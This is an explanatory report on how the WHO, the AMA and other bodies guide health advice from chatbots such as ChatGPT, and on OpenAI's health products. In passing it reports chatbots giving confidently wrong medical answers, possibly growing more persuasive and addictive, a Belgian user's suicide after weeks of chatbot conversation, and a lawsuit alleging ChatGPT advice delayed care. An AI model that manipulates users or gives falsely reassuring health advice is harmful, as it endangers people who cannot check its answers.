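# Guidance from the WHO and medical associations on health advice from ChatGPT and similar chatbots

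## The World Health Organization: evidence of benefit before wide use

Since 2023 the World Health Organization (WHO), the American Medical Association and several other professional bodies have issued guidance on asking general-purpose chatbots, the best known of which is OpenAI's ChatGPT, about one's health. Most of this guidance is soft governance, meaning statements, principles and recommendations that have no legal force and can do little more than persuade governments, hospitals and companies to change their conduct.

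A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. When someone types in a blood result or a question about a rash, the model builds a reply by predicting one word after another. In a later stage of training, people rank alternative answers and the developers adjust the model towards the ones people prefer. The WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) says that the models "have no conception of what they are producing". Even after the ranking stage, the WHO argued, a model has learnt to produce information that looks like facts, so an invented reference reads as smoothly as a real one. Chatbots have improved considerably since then. Many now search the web before answering, which helps with outdated information, though the WHO pointed out that a search can also introduce new falsehoods.

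Most of what is known about how many people use chatbots for health advice comes from OpenAI. Its report *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) puts health care at more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide. About one in four of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million regular users asks about it in a given week, and more than 40 million people do so every day. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal eClinicalMedicine, cites a slightly higher weekly figure from OpenAI of over 230 million people. According to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), OpenAI worked from anonymised conversations and a user survey, and people were decoding medical bills and appealing insurance denials as well as diagnosing themselves. The 40 million is therefore not a count of people who ask a chatbot each day what is wrong with them, and nobody outside OpenAI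 can say how many do.

The WHO, the United Nations' health agency, cannot take a chatbot off the market, fine its maker or order a trial, but national governments can. The agency can give health ministries wording to copy into a law or, often more quickly, into a purchasing contract. It recommends using contracts in countries that have no AI law and no regulator able to enforce one. A government that buys an AI tool for its hospitals can make outside audits a condition of the sale, but this does not cover apps that people download themselves.

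### The statement of May 2023

The WHO (2023) first took a public position on chatbots on 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. It complained that people were not applying the caution to LLMs that they would normally apply to any new technology. It warned that biased training data could lead to misleading answers, and that answers could look authoritative and be completely wrong, "especially for health-related responses". It was also concerned that developers might have used data without consent to train models and might fail to protect what users typed in, and that people could use the models to mass-produce convincing health disinformation. It advised policy-makers to look after patient safety "while technology firms work to commercialize LLMs".

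The statement also restated six principles from the WHO's 2021 guidance on AI, which a group of 20 experts had agreed by consensus:

- protect autonomy, so that humans stay in control of medical decisions;
- promote well-being, safety and the public interest;
- ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility;
- foster responsibility and accountability, including a route to redress for people harmed;
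- ensure inclusiveness and equity;
- promote AI that is responsive and sustainable.

The experts did not have chatbots in mind. The WHO later acknowledged that in 2021 it had seen no evidence that generative AI would be widely available so soon.

The WHO stands apart in proposing that "clear evidence of benefit be measured" before LLMs came into "widespread use in routine health care". It applied this to use by "individuals" as well as by clinicians, health managers and policy-makers. Including individuals makes this a much larger request, because a hospital's managers can wait for a study before they buy, but nobody is in a position to require the same of a person with a phone and a worrying lump.

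The statement also did not define the evidence. The 2024 guidance comes closer, repeating a 2021 recommendation that regulators require sound evidence from prospective randomised trials rather than accept laboratory comparisons of a system with existing datasets. In such a trial, researchers randomly assign people to use the tool or do without it, then follow what happens to them. A high exam score counts for little by that standard. Several models had passed the US medical licensing examination by the time the WHO wrote, but it objected that reproducing medical knowledge in a written test is not the same as providing safe care.

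### The guidance of January 2024

The full guidance followed on 18 January 2024. It covers large multimodal models (LMMs), the WHO's term for general-purpose models that take in and produce several kinds of data, such as text and images. It also covers LLMs. The WHO sorts the uses of these models into five groups: diagnosis and clinical care, patient-guided use, clerical work, medical and nursing education, and scientific research including drug development. Patient-guided use includes asking ChatGPT about one's symptoms. The WHO sees benefits in this group, including a better understanding of one's own condition and help finding a clinical trial.

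The WHO names six risks. The most obvious is a false or incomplete answer, which is worse for a layperson than for a doctor because the layperson has no basis for challenging it. The WHO cites a test in which models asked to summarise a simple set of facts made things up between 3% and 27% of the time, though the models dated from 2023 and the exact rates are a poor guide to today's. The second risk is manipulation. Chatbots may become more persuasive and more addictive, and the WHO mentions a case in Belgium in which an anxious person died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversation with one. The third risk is to privacy. Companies may keep what users type and use it to improve their models, and one chatbot mistakenly showed users other people's chat histories.

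The other three risks are less familiar. A patient who relies wholly on a chatbot may see less of clinicians, and so lose the general support and health promotion that come with a visit. A patient may also suffer what philosophers call epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. If a model has no concept for what a patient is going through, perhaps because people with that disability hardly appear in its training data, it may fail to recognise the experience, and the patient may go without proper care. The last risk is that care moves outside the health system. The WHO places chatbots in a "grey zone" between clinical products, which regulators examine closely, and wellness products, which they mostly leave alone. This risk seems the most important of the six, because it makes the others hard to see. Hospitals keep charts and usually have a reporting system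 for injuries caused by drugs, but very likely nobody records it when a chatbot wrongly reassures someone at home.

### Who should do what

The WHO divides responsibility along what it calls the AI value chain. Developers build the model, providers adapt it into a product or service, and deployers make it available to users. One company can be all three, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The guidance contains 41 recommendations, none of them addressed to the person asking a chatbot a question. Ten are for developers, three are for deployers and nearly all the rest are for governments.

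The WHO says governments should, "as resources permit", assign a new or existing agency to assess and approve models and applications "intended for use in health care or medicine". Both quoted phrases leave gaps. The first excuses countries that cannot afford a regulator. The second depends on intended use, the purpose a maker states or implies for its product. The WHO quotes one regulator's view that a general-purpose model is unlikely to count as a medical device (a product, including software, for diagnosis, treatment or prevention) if its developer makes no medical claims. It also cites a legal analysis that chatbots giving medical advice, which can include such general-purpose models, probably are devices under EU and US rules.

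The WHO partly addresses this in the body of the document, but not in its recommendations. A developer that does not want its model used for health can block health questions, or attach a clear warning and direct people to a proper service. A developer that does neither takes on the same responsibilities as one that intended the use. Under that rule, a developer could not avoid responsibility by leaving its model's purpose unstated, and it would matter less whether the company had launched a dedicated health product, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Health in January 2026. But the WHO did not recommend that regulators assess every general-purpose model. Its experts worried that only the largest companies could afford to comply, which would lock in their dominance.

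Of the WHO's recommendations, audits after release best fit a product already in use. The WHO says that when a company deploys a model on a large scale, governments should require independent third parties to audit it and assess its impact, including on data protection and human rights. The auditors should publish the results and break them down by type of user, for example by age, race or disability. This breakdown would show whether a chatbot that does well on average does badly for one group. The WHO does not define "large scale", but a chatbot used by 230 million people a week would meet any reasonable definition.

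The WHO says developers should involve patients, clinicians and other likely users from the early stages of design, and let them raise ethical issues and comment on the product. It suggests doing this through "human oversight colleges" that include health-care professionals and patients. It also wants governments to use these colleges later to check that tools for clinical decisions are used properly and do not undermine patients' rights. The WHO does not specify whether the colleges could stop a tool or delay its release, or could only give advice.

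The WHO recommends that governments make sure an injured person can claim compensation, however hard it is to decide which company was at fault. One method would be a presumption of causality. If a company broke a relevant duty and a link to the harm is likely, the court would presume the link and the company would have to disprove it. The WHO also raises strict liability, under which fault would not matter, and no-fault funds like those some countries run for vaccine injuries. It points to a gap in the United States, where a patient hurt after asking a model directly for advice might get no compensation because professional liability rules do not cover AI systems.

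### The warning about poorer countries

Much of the press coverage in January 2024 was about the risk to poorer countries. *Medical AI could be ‘dangerous’ for poorer nations, WHO warns* (Adam, 2024) reported that the agency thought the technology could do harm in lower-income countries in particular. The agency reasoned that because the models' data come mostly from rich countries, a model asked how to treat a disease may describe an approach that requires equipment, drugs and specialists that a poor country lacks. Most models also worked best in English at the time and were more likely to produce falsehoods in other languages. In GZERO Media's *The WHO’s AI warning*, a WHO official said that the last thing the agency wanted was for the technology to spread or amplify existing inequities and biases.

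Subscription fees might put the better models out of poor people's reach, or a cheap chatbot might become the only care they get while wealthier people keep their doctors. The WHO also feared that health ministries would spend money on AI that should go to treatments already known to work. As a remedy, it said that rich countries and the biggest technology companies must not write the international rules on their own. That is reasonable, but changing how countries make rules would take years to help a patient in a village clinic, if it ever did.

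### S.A.R.A.H., the WHO's own chatbot

On 2 April 2024, less than eleven weeks after publishing this guidance, the WHO released a chatbot to the public. S.A.R.A.H., short for Smart AI Resource Assistant for Health, was a talking avatar that discussed subjects such as healthy eating, tobacco and mental health in eight languages. *WHO’s new AI-powered chatbot SARAH is available 24/7 and in eight languages* (Nix, 2024) and GZERO Media both reported that it ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model's training data stopped in September 2021.

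Reporting for Bloomberg, Nix found errors that followed from the choice of model. S.A.R.A.H. said the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab was still in clinical trials, more than a year after US regulators approved it in January 2023. It could not give details from a recent WHO report on hepatitis deaths until the user prompted it a second time to check the WHO's website. A radiologist, Ramin Javan, asked where to get a mammogram in Washington, DC, and got no answer. None of these errors would have hurt anyone badly, but they are awkward for an agency that had just told developers to keep training data up to date.

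The WHO's call for evidence of benefit before "widespread use in routine health care" arguably did not apply to S.A.R.A.H., a prototype that gave lifestyle tips. The chatbot offered no diagnosis and often told people to consult their health-care provider. The website warned that answers might be inaccurate, as the WHO asks deployers to do in its guidance. Alain Labrique, the WHO's director of digital health, told Bloomberg that such tools were no substitute for a trained clinician.

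The defence is weaker on other points. The WHO released S.A.R.A.H. to the public before inviting researchers to study it, the reverse of the order it had proposed in 2023. In its guidance, it had worried that people would credit chatbots with human qualities, and had suggested that laws could stop chatbots from using phrases like "I think". Yet S.A.R.A.H. had a face and used the visitor's camera to respond to facial expressions. The WHO also wanted companies to be held responsible for the false content their models produce, but its own disclaimer, as quoted by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, read "WHO takes no responsibility for any conversation content". *The WHO's unhealthy approach to artificial intelligence*, an opinion piece in Healthcare IT News, accused the agency of going ahead despite clearly knowing the risks. That is harsh for such a cautious product, but the agency did give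 itself an exception that it had not offered to anyone else.

The WHO has since written internal rules on AI, in an entry posted by Neha Pujari (2026), that allow staff to use assistants like S.A.R.A.H. to give the public health information but forbid using AI to give medical advice that no health professional has verified. This distinction between information and advice works for a chatbot that covers only tobacco and diet, but it can break down in a single ChatGPT conversation when someone asks what a drug does and then whether to stop taking it.

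### Whether anyone would wait

Chatbots need evidence before wide use for the same reason medicines need testing: patients cannot judge a drug by looking at it or a fluent answer by reading it, so someone has to check beforehand. This is more pressing because so many people use chatbots. If one in a thousand of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health care each day got seriously bad advice (an invented rate, for illustration), that would be 40,000 people a day. The WHO also warned in 2023 that rushing out untested systems could, in the longer term, erode trust in AI and delay the benefits that good systems might bring.

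ChatGPT was already in wide use when the WHO issued its first statement. By one estimate the WHO cites, it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, four months earlier. Waiting for evidence also has drawbacks, above all for people who have no doctor to ask. The WHO expects a worldwide shortage of 10 million health workers by 2030 and accepts that safe, effective models might help to fill the gap. It also reports a study in which evaluators compared answers to 195 questions from an online forum and preferred the chatbot's to the physicians' nearly 80% of the time. These preferences don't show that the answers improved anyone's health, which is the evidence the WHO asked for, but they do suggest that the alternative to a chatbot is often not very good.

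The WHO has never answered the objection directly, but in 2024 it conceded a good part of it. It wrote that policy-makers may be unable to get evidence on how widely to use these models "until they are already developed and used". This is hard to reconcile with its 2023 demand for evidence of benefit before wide use, and it explains why the later document puts so much emphasis on audits after release. The two positions are consistent if the 2023 demand applies to institutions, since a health ministry can still refuse to buy a chatbot until someone has shown that it helps. For individuals, the demand was already out of date when the WHO made it, and the remaining task is to study their existing use and make it safer.

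The agency's later statements tend to take the same position. It had promised to update the 2024 guidance as the technology changed, but in May 2026 its main web page on the subject, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health*, still listed the original edition, though the models had gone through several generations since. The page also described a "pacing gap" between technology and law. Late in 2025 the WHO's European office ran a five-week online discussion with participants from 105 countries. UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance* reports the conclusion, still aimed at health systems, that countries should measure progress by their readiness to govern AI and not by how fast they deploy it.

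In January 2026, more than 30 experts met at an online workshop supported by the WHO to discuss people, many of them young, who turn to chatbots for emotional support. The WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) describes the tools these people use as "neither designed nor tested for mental health". Sameer Pujari, who leads the agency's work on AI, said that adoption had far outstripped investment in understanding the effects. The experts recommended that governments, health systems and industry treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, and that their response cover every generative AI product, whatever its maker says it is for. That would close the intended-use gap that the 2024 guidance only partly closed, though a workshop's recommendations carry even less force than formal guidance. The experts also called for monitoring long-term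 outcomes such as emotional dependence, and for designing mental health tools together with people who have experienced mental illness.

The WHO's guidance still offers little to people who ask chatbots for health advice. Clive Flashman of the organisation Patient Safety Learning argues in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (2026) for teaching the public how to use commercial AI tools for their health. The WHO's nearest equivalent is a 2024 recommendation to improve public understanding of AI so that people can identify acceptable uses. That falls short of showing them how to describe a symptom or when to call an ambulance instead. The companies have no agreed practice to follow either. At the January workshop, Caroline Figueroa of Delft University of Technology said there was an urgent need for consensus on how a chatbot should refer a user in crisis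 to human help, and on who is accountable when it doesn't.

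## The American Medical Association and other professional bodies: a physician in charge

The American Medical Association (AMA) gives patients some of the practical help that the WHO leaves out, including wording they can type into a chatbot. It also asks Congress to set binding rules for chatbot companies. Both reflect its demand for physician oversight, which requires a doctor to direct or review what an AI system does in a patient's care.

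### How the AMA makes policy

The AMA (2026) describes its House of Delegates as its policy-making body. State medical societies and specialist associations send the delegates, who meet in June and November. Nearly 700 doctors and medical students attended the June 2026 meeting (AMA, 2026). Some of the delegates' resolutions only state a view, while others direct the AMA's leaders to act, often by lobbying. The votes on AI in 2018 and 2019 became what the AMA calls the "bedrock" of its work with congressional committees and state societies. The Board of Trustees can also act between meetings, as it did in November 2023 when it approved principles for lobbying on AI.

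A vote of the House binds only the AMA's own staff. The vote's influence depends on how far lawmakers believe the AMA speaks for doctors, and many doctors are not members. According to AMA figures prepared for the delegates in 2026, only 21% of eligible members of the American Association of Hip and Knee Surgeons and 20% of those in the American Epilepsy Society belonged to the AMA.

The AMA is not hostile to AI. Its 2026 survey found that 72% of physicians use AI in clinical practice, up from 48% a year earlier. In a November 2025 letter to a Senate committee, it asked for physician oversight but also warned that fragmented or duplicative rules could hinder adoption, according to *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities* in Becker's Hospital Review.

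The AMA prefers to read "AI" as "augmented intelligence", meaning tools that support a physician's judgement rather than replace it. Lagasse (2025), in *AMA says doctors should be at the forefront of AI*, explains the choice as a matter of emphasis, but the term also assumes that a doctor is involved. If AI is by definition something that helps a doctor, then using it without one is already a misuse. The term does not obviously cover someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash without involving a doctor.

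### The first policies on chatbots

In June 2023, a month after the WHO's first statement, AMA delegates merged three resolutions on AI into one. According to Robeznieks in *Educate patients about misleading AI-generated medical advice*, the merged resolution directed the AMA to study the benefits and unforeseen consequences of LLMs, propose state and federal regulations within a year, and help the federal government protect patients from false or misleading AI medical advice. It also directed the AMA to support scientific journals in setting rules on authors' use of AI.

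The delegates encouraged physicians to teach patients about the benefits and risks of consumer chatbots. Unlike the WHO, they did not ask anyone to wait for evidence before using one. This advice was supposed to reach patients through their doctors, so it could do little for people who rarely see a doctor.

The regulations took longer than planned. According to MDedge's *AMA Wrestles With AI But Acts on Prior Authorization, Other Concerns*, the delegates intensely debated a report and two resolutions at their next annual meeting but could not agree, so they postponed the decision until November. One of the resolutions would have made "augmented intelligence" the preferred term.

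The policy the House adopted in November 2024 is much tougher than the one from 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprints it in full. The policy calls for national rules and states that "voluntary compliance is not sufficient". It requires that a "qualified human" be able to intervene in clinical decisions that AI influences, and intervene earlier when the possible harm to the patient is greater. It says that developers must accept liability when their system fails or misdiagnoses, and carry insurance for it, but that physicians should not be liable for a tool if they had no reason to know of concerns about its quality or safety.

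Most of this concerns AI inside a clinic, a hospital or an insurance company. Only one clause deals directly with people asking chatbots about symptoms. It says clinicians should know the risks and be ready to counsel patients on the limits of the advice. The liability rules apply more broadly, because the policy repeats them in a passage on misinformation that covers AI developers in general and the content their tools generate. On a plain reading, this includes the maker of a consumer chatbot.

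### The April 2026 letters to Congress

On 22 April 2026 the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, wrote to the leaders of three congressional caucuses about chatbots and mental health. Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026) gives the fullest account of what he asked for:

- **Disclosure.** A chatbot should tell users that it is a machine, and whether any clinician is overseeing the conversation.
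- **No posing as a clinician.** No AI tool should present itself as a licensed professional, and the Federal Trade Commission should be able to penalise companies for deception.
- **Limits on diagnosis and treatment.** The law should prohibit chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions, and a tool that crosses this line should face review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).
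- **Crisis detection.** Chatbots should recognise signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, use language that calms the user, and hand the person over to suitable help.
- **Safety reporting.** Developers should monitor their products after release and report serious incidents, with closer scrutiny of tools that children and adolescents use.
- **Limits on advertising.** Congress should discourage advertising inside mental health chatbots and ban it for minors, and sponsors should have no influence on the answers.
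- **Privacy.** Companies should limit how long they keep sensitive conversations, obtain clear consent for how they use the data, and restrain AI agents that can act in a user's email or calendar.

The AMA added that a simple disclaimer should not be enough to avoid regulatory review, because even with one, a generative model can move from casual conversation to something close to therapy within a single session. This is stricter than the WHO's guidance, under which a clear warning and a referral can be enough. The AMA's approach would give more weight to what a chatbot does in conversation than to its maker's stated purpose.

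The line between general information and diagnosis is still unclear. Suppose someone describes a month of bad sleep and no appetite, and the chatbot replies that these are common signs of depression. A company would call the reply general information, while a psychiatrist might well call it the start of a diagnosis. According to Healthcare Dive, the letters include a request for Congress to direct the FDA to clarify which tools are general wellness products and which need review. It is also unclear whether the prohibition would still bar a chatbot that passed such a review from treating people.

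The requests cover only mental health. They would not apply to a chatbot that offered a confident opinion on chest pain or a lump, although more people ask chatbots about physical health. In a poll by the research group KFF, cited by Healthcare Dive, nearly 30% of Americans had asked a chatbot about their physical health in the past year, and one in six about their mental health. The AMA probably started where the reported harm was worst and political action was easiest. Several young users had died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, and some states had already acted. In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI for therapeutic decisions, and California required chatbot developers to monitor conversations for suicidal thinking. Congress is harder to persuade, because the caucuses that received the letters are informal groups with no power to pass a bill, and Healthcare Dive describes the Trump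 administration's approach to AI as largely deregulatory.

### Five prompts for patients

In May 2026 the AMA published an infographic for patients with five prompts to use with a chatbot. Patients can ask for the common causes of a set of symptoms and the details that would help tell them apart. They can also ask the chatbot to explain a medical term or a doctor's instructions in simple words, to take account of their age, lifestyle and goals, to compare treatments for a condition that a doctor has already diagnosed, and to suggest questions for the next appointment. The AMA cautions that patients should never use AI in an emergency, should not rely on it for diagnosis or treatment decisions, and should protect their privacy.

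This is more useful than a general warning and realistic about what people do. The prompts about simple explanations and questions for the doctor carry little risk and could make a short appointment go much better. Marc Succi, a physician at Mass General Brigham who studies these models, told Medical Economics that he would be comfortable using AI for patient-friendly explanations, which he put in the same low-risk group as billing and visit notes.

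The AMA's prompt about symptoms begins what doctors call differential diagnosis, which means listing the possible causes of a complaint and then finding the details that distinguish them. The AMA is therefore recommending a prompt that starts a diagnosis while telling people not to rely on AI for one. Its advice "never in an emergency" helps only people who already know they are having one. A person with mild chest discomfort may be asking the chatbot because they can't tell. The infographic would be better with a short list of symptoms for which people should call an ambulance instead of asking a chatbot.

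By April 2026, patients were already bringing chatbots' interpretations of their test results to appointments, without waiting for the AMA's prompts. In Medical Economics, Amber Maraccini of the software company Medallia advised doctors to go through the interpretation with the patient rather than dismiss it. She added that when patients say the chatbot is easier to talk to, they are usually commenting on the doctor.

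### The votes of June 2026 and the question of a licence

In June 2026 the House of Delegates directed the AMA to seek laws on autonomous and semiautonomous AI in diagnosis, prescribing and care management. Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* lists the conditions. Such a tool must work within a physician-led team and "be used at the direction of the treating physician". It must not disrupt continuity of care, must have auditable data showing that it is safe and effective, and must be subject to regulation, including on liability.

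The delegates also voted for training before doctors use AI to write medical notes, and for audits of the AI tools that insurers use when they refuse to pay for care. The AMA summed up the new policies by saying that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker.

A MedPage Today report on the debate, reposted as Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), includes a colleague's story relayed by Avani Patel, a delegate from Mississippi. In the story, an AI program mistook a patient's haemoglobin level of 11.2 for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and diagnosed diabetes. This second-hand anecdote does not show how often this happens, but a doctor with the laboratory report in hand would catch this sort of mistake in seconds.

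Several speakers were worried about Utah, where a state pilot allows an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions. Tyroch, a physician, had proposed in March that the AMA draft model laws against licensing AI "providers". She pointed to other signs that AI might soon practise on its own, including a bill in Congress that would let FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs and model legislation for an autonomous AI provider from the Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas. In June the AMA's House of Delegates ordered a study of licensing instead of the model laws she wanted.

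By October the AMA had a framework for AI agents. Its main principle, which Bruce (2026) reported in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, seems to leave room for a system that proves itself. In November a new AMA policy ruled out licensing AI as a physician, which would have been one way to recognise such a system. The AMA headed its account "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI", and said in its press release that it was drawing "a clear line" between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine. The two positions are compatible if AI can earn a larger role under a doctor but can never practise independently.

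The policy has no direct effect, since state medical boards issue licences and state legislatures decide what the boards may do. It also has little bearing on consumer chatbots, which have never needed a licence. Refusing to license AI systems also has a drawback, because a licence would bring an entry test, a regulator, and a way to suspend a system that did harm. If lawmakers take the AMA's advice on licensing but ignore its requests for binding rules, the chatbots people already use will stay as loosely regulated as they are now.

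### Where other bodies differ

Not all AMA members wanted the June resolution. The American Academy of Family Physicians preferred further study of what its speaker, LaTasha Seliby Perkins, called a very complicated issue. The academy supports AI where physicians can verify the output, and considers it inadvisable for clinical decisions where they can't. This test is slightly looser than the AMA's, because a doctor can check a result without having directed the tool from the start. But Perkins shared the AMA's concern about Utah, saying that refills of drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression "are not merely administrative transactions".

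Like the AMA, the World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, treats AI as a support for the physician's judgement. Its 2025 statement on AI keeps the physician responsible for the decision. As an international body, it has no legislature to lobby, so it depends on its national members to get the statement into law.

The American Psychological Association differs more from the AMA. Its November 2025 health advisory covers chatbots and wellness apps that people use for their mental health. It agrees with the AMA that these should not replace professional care, but that care can come from any qualified mental health provider, not only a physician. The advisory also gives more attention to gaps in the research and to the shortage of affordable care that leads people to use chatbots. The AMA's letters mention that shortage mainly as a reason good tools might help.

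### The case for a doctor

The best argument for physician oversight is accountability. A doctor has a name, a licence that a board can take away, and insurance that pays when a patient wins a claim, while someone harmed by a chatbot's advice has only its terms of service to rely on. The AMA weakens this argument somewhat by asking that physicians not be liable for tools they had no reason to doubt, but it would move that liability to developers, so in principle somebody would still pay.

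A doctor can also examine the patient. A chatbot has only what the patient thinks to mention, perhaps with a photograph or a test result. It cannot press on an abdomen, and it may never learn that the person describing a headache is also slurring their words. Models are now very good at reasoning from facts someone has already gathered, but less good at keeping alternative diagnoses open. Medical Economics reports a study in JAMA Network Open, with Succi as corresponding author, that tested 21 leading models on 29 standardised cases. The models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. Succi considers that gap the real safety risk. It matters most early on, when the patient has mentioned only a couple of symptoms and the chatbot should ask about others.

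A family doctor may also know that a patient plays down pain, stopped their last drug because of the cost, or lost a parent to the disease in question. This advantage is shrinking as chatbots connect to medical records, and people who see a different doctor each time never had it.

### The objection that doctors are protecting their territory

The AMA calls itself "the physicians' powerful ally", and its policies on AI would preserve physicians' work, income and authority. That does not make them wrong, but some of the details are hard to explain by safety alone. The clearest example is that the 2024 policy counts only a licensed physician as a "qualified human". In many US states a nurse practitioner may diagnose and prescribe without a doctor's supervision, yet under this policy that nurse could not be the human who checks an AI system's work. The title of Tyroch's proposal includes "scope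 of practice", the usual name for disputes over which professions may do what.

The objection has become more serious as the models have improved. In August 2026 a piece in JAMA by Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and colleagues argued that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that they also claim keeping a human in the loop may make outcomes worse. They expect doctors' skills to decline as doctors rely on AI. If so, oversight would weaken over time, because doctors who have stopped making diagnoses would be less able to notice wrong ones.

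Whyte replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, which he called an art. That doesn't answer the claim about outcomes, since patients will care more about getting a correct diagnosis sooner than about whether art was involved. He also asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. He is right that they wouldn't, but he chose the easiest case for his argument, because emergency rooms have doctors and most questions to chatbots come from people elsewhere.

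The AMA's position is most open to criticism on access to care. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Hodges, 2026) summarises a JAMA Network argument that the shortage of clinicians creates urgent demand for AI that can make decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Requiring a doctor's direction does nothing for people who have no doctor, and it may remove the only help they can get at night in a rural county.

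The AMA's better answer came from the floor of the House in June. Leanna Knight, a Rhode Island delegate, warned that companies and health systems might deploy AI mostly in poor communities, leaving vulnerable patients with "algorithmic care instead of direct physician evaluation". The WHO has the same fear about poorer countries. The fear is reasonable, because a cheap substitute reduces the pressure to train and pay doctors to work in places that lack them. But it is an argument for more doctors, which a rule about oversight doesn't provide. In its April letters, the AMA conceded that "well-designed, purpose-built" tools could help patients who would otherwise struggle to get mental health care. It has not yet said who would oversee such a tool when the patient has no physician.

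## OpenAI: support for patients, with clinicians still responsible

On 22 April 2026, the day the AMA wrote to Congress, OpenAI released a free chatbot for clinicians and a set of proposals for US health policy, *Keeping Patients First* (2026). In the proposals, OpenAI accepts that human practitioners should "remain ultimately responsible" for diagnosis and treatment, which is also the AMA's position. It is much less clear who is responsible when someone asks ChatGPT about a symptom and no practitioner is involved.

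### The case for access

OpenAI begins its argument with how hard it is to get care in the United States. In its own survey, three in five US adults said they had recently used AI to understand symptoms, prepare for a visit or make sense of a clinician's instructions. OpenAI also says that most health conversations on ChatGPT happen outside normal clinic hours, and that people in underserved rural areas send nearly 600,000 health messages a week. The company admits that AI will not reopen a closed hospital, but says it can explain a test result and help people prepare for an appointment or know when to contact a clinician before a problem becomes an emergency.

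The figure on clinic hours is weaker evidence than it seems. A clinic that opens from nine to five on weekdays is open for 40 of the week's 168 hours, so if people asked questions at an even rate all week, about three-quarters of the questions would come while it was closed. The rural figure is also small compared with the billions of health messages that OpenAI counts each week, though that total is worldwide. Most people probably use ChatGPT because it is convenient, and some because they have nobody else to ask. The access argument is strong for the second group, even if that group is small.

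### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 for a small group of early users. They could connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, then ask how their cholesterol was changing or what to raise with their doctor. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The phrase is both a warning to users and a statement of intended use, which matters to regulators.

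The first version of ChatGPT Health was a separate space inside ChatGPT. OpenAI stored health conversations apart from other chats and did not use them to train its foundation models. ChatGPT could bring facts from ordinary chats into the health space, but could not take health information out. Americans had little privacy protection beyond these promises. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that the US has no general privacy law. HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy, covers data held by health-care providers and insurers, so each technology company sets its own rules for other health data.

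On 23 July, OpenAI began opening the feature to all US adults with a ChatGPT account and stopped requiring people to use the separate space. It dropped the requirement because more than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside that space, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). With permission, ChatGPT can now use connected records in any conversation, for example to allow for a food allergy when it suggests a restaurant. It asks for permission each time unless the user tells it to stop asking.

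OpenAI still promises not to train its models on connected records or conversations that use them, and not to use either to target advertising. Other conversations follow the user's ordinary training setting. If someone describes a lump but hasn't connected any records, OpenAI may train on that conversation unless they have opted out. In January, the same conversation would have been automatically exempt from training if it took place inside the health space. OpenAI had a fair reason for the change, since a protected space does little good if people hold most of their health conversations elsewhere. But it could have solved that problem by instead extending the January promise to every health conversation.

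At a briefing for the July launch, Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice-president of health product, said the company's models could now reason at a "better than clinician level". The Verge's *OpenAI is making big claims as it rolls out ChatGPT Health* reports that when journalists asked for more detail, the company's health lead, Karan Singhal, said he would "temper" the claim, though he pointed to individual studies. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants your medical records* notes that days earlier a Florida pastor had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care for a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The suit also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

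OpenAI has some evidence for Alexander's claim. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these replies with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians on every criterion, including accuracy and completeness. It also found that the model missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for missing information.

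That is an impressive result, especially for a free model, and it partly addresses the WHO's worry that subscription fees would put good models out of poor people's reach. But OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and writing to a stranger is only a small part of a doctor's work. The result supports the claim that ChatGPT writes better answers than doctors do, which is narrower than what Alexander said. Her claim also weakens OpenAI's safety advice. In the July announcement, OpenAI tells people to discuss medical decisions with their health-care provider, but anyone who believes the chatbot reasons better than the provider has less reason to do so.

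### Tools for hospitals and clinicians

The day after it announced ChatGPT Health, OpenAI (2026) introduced ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for hospitals. It cites medical sources so that staff can check its answers, and it can draw on a hospital's own policies. The hospital keeps control of patient data, and OpenAI offers to sign a contract that supports HIPAA compliance. Patients may therefore have stronger legal protection when a hospital enters their records into ChatGPT than when they enter the records themselves.

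ChatGPT for Clinicians followed in April. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that it is free for any verified physician, nurse practitioner, physician assistant or pharmacist in the United States. The AMA would not count every one of these professionals as a "qualified human".

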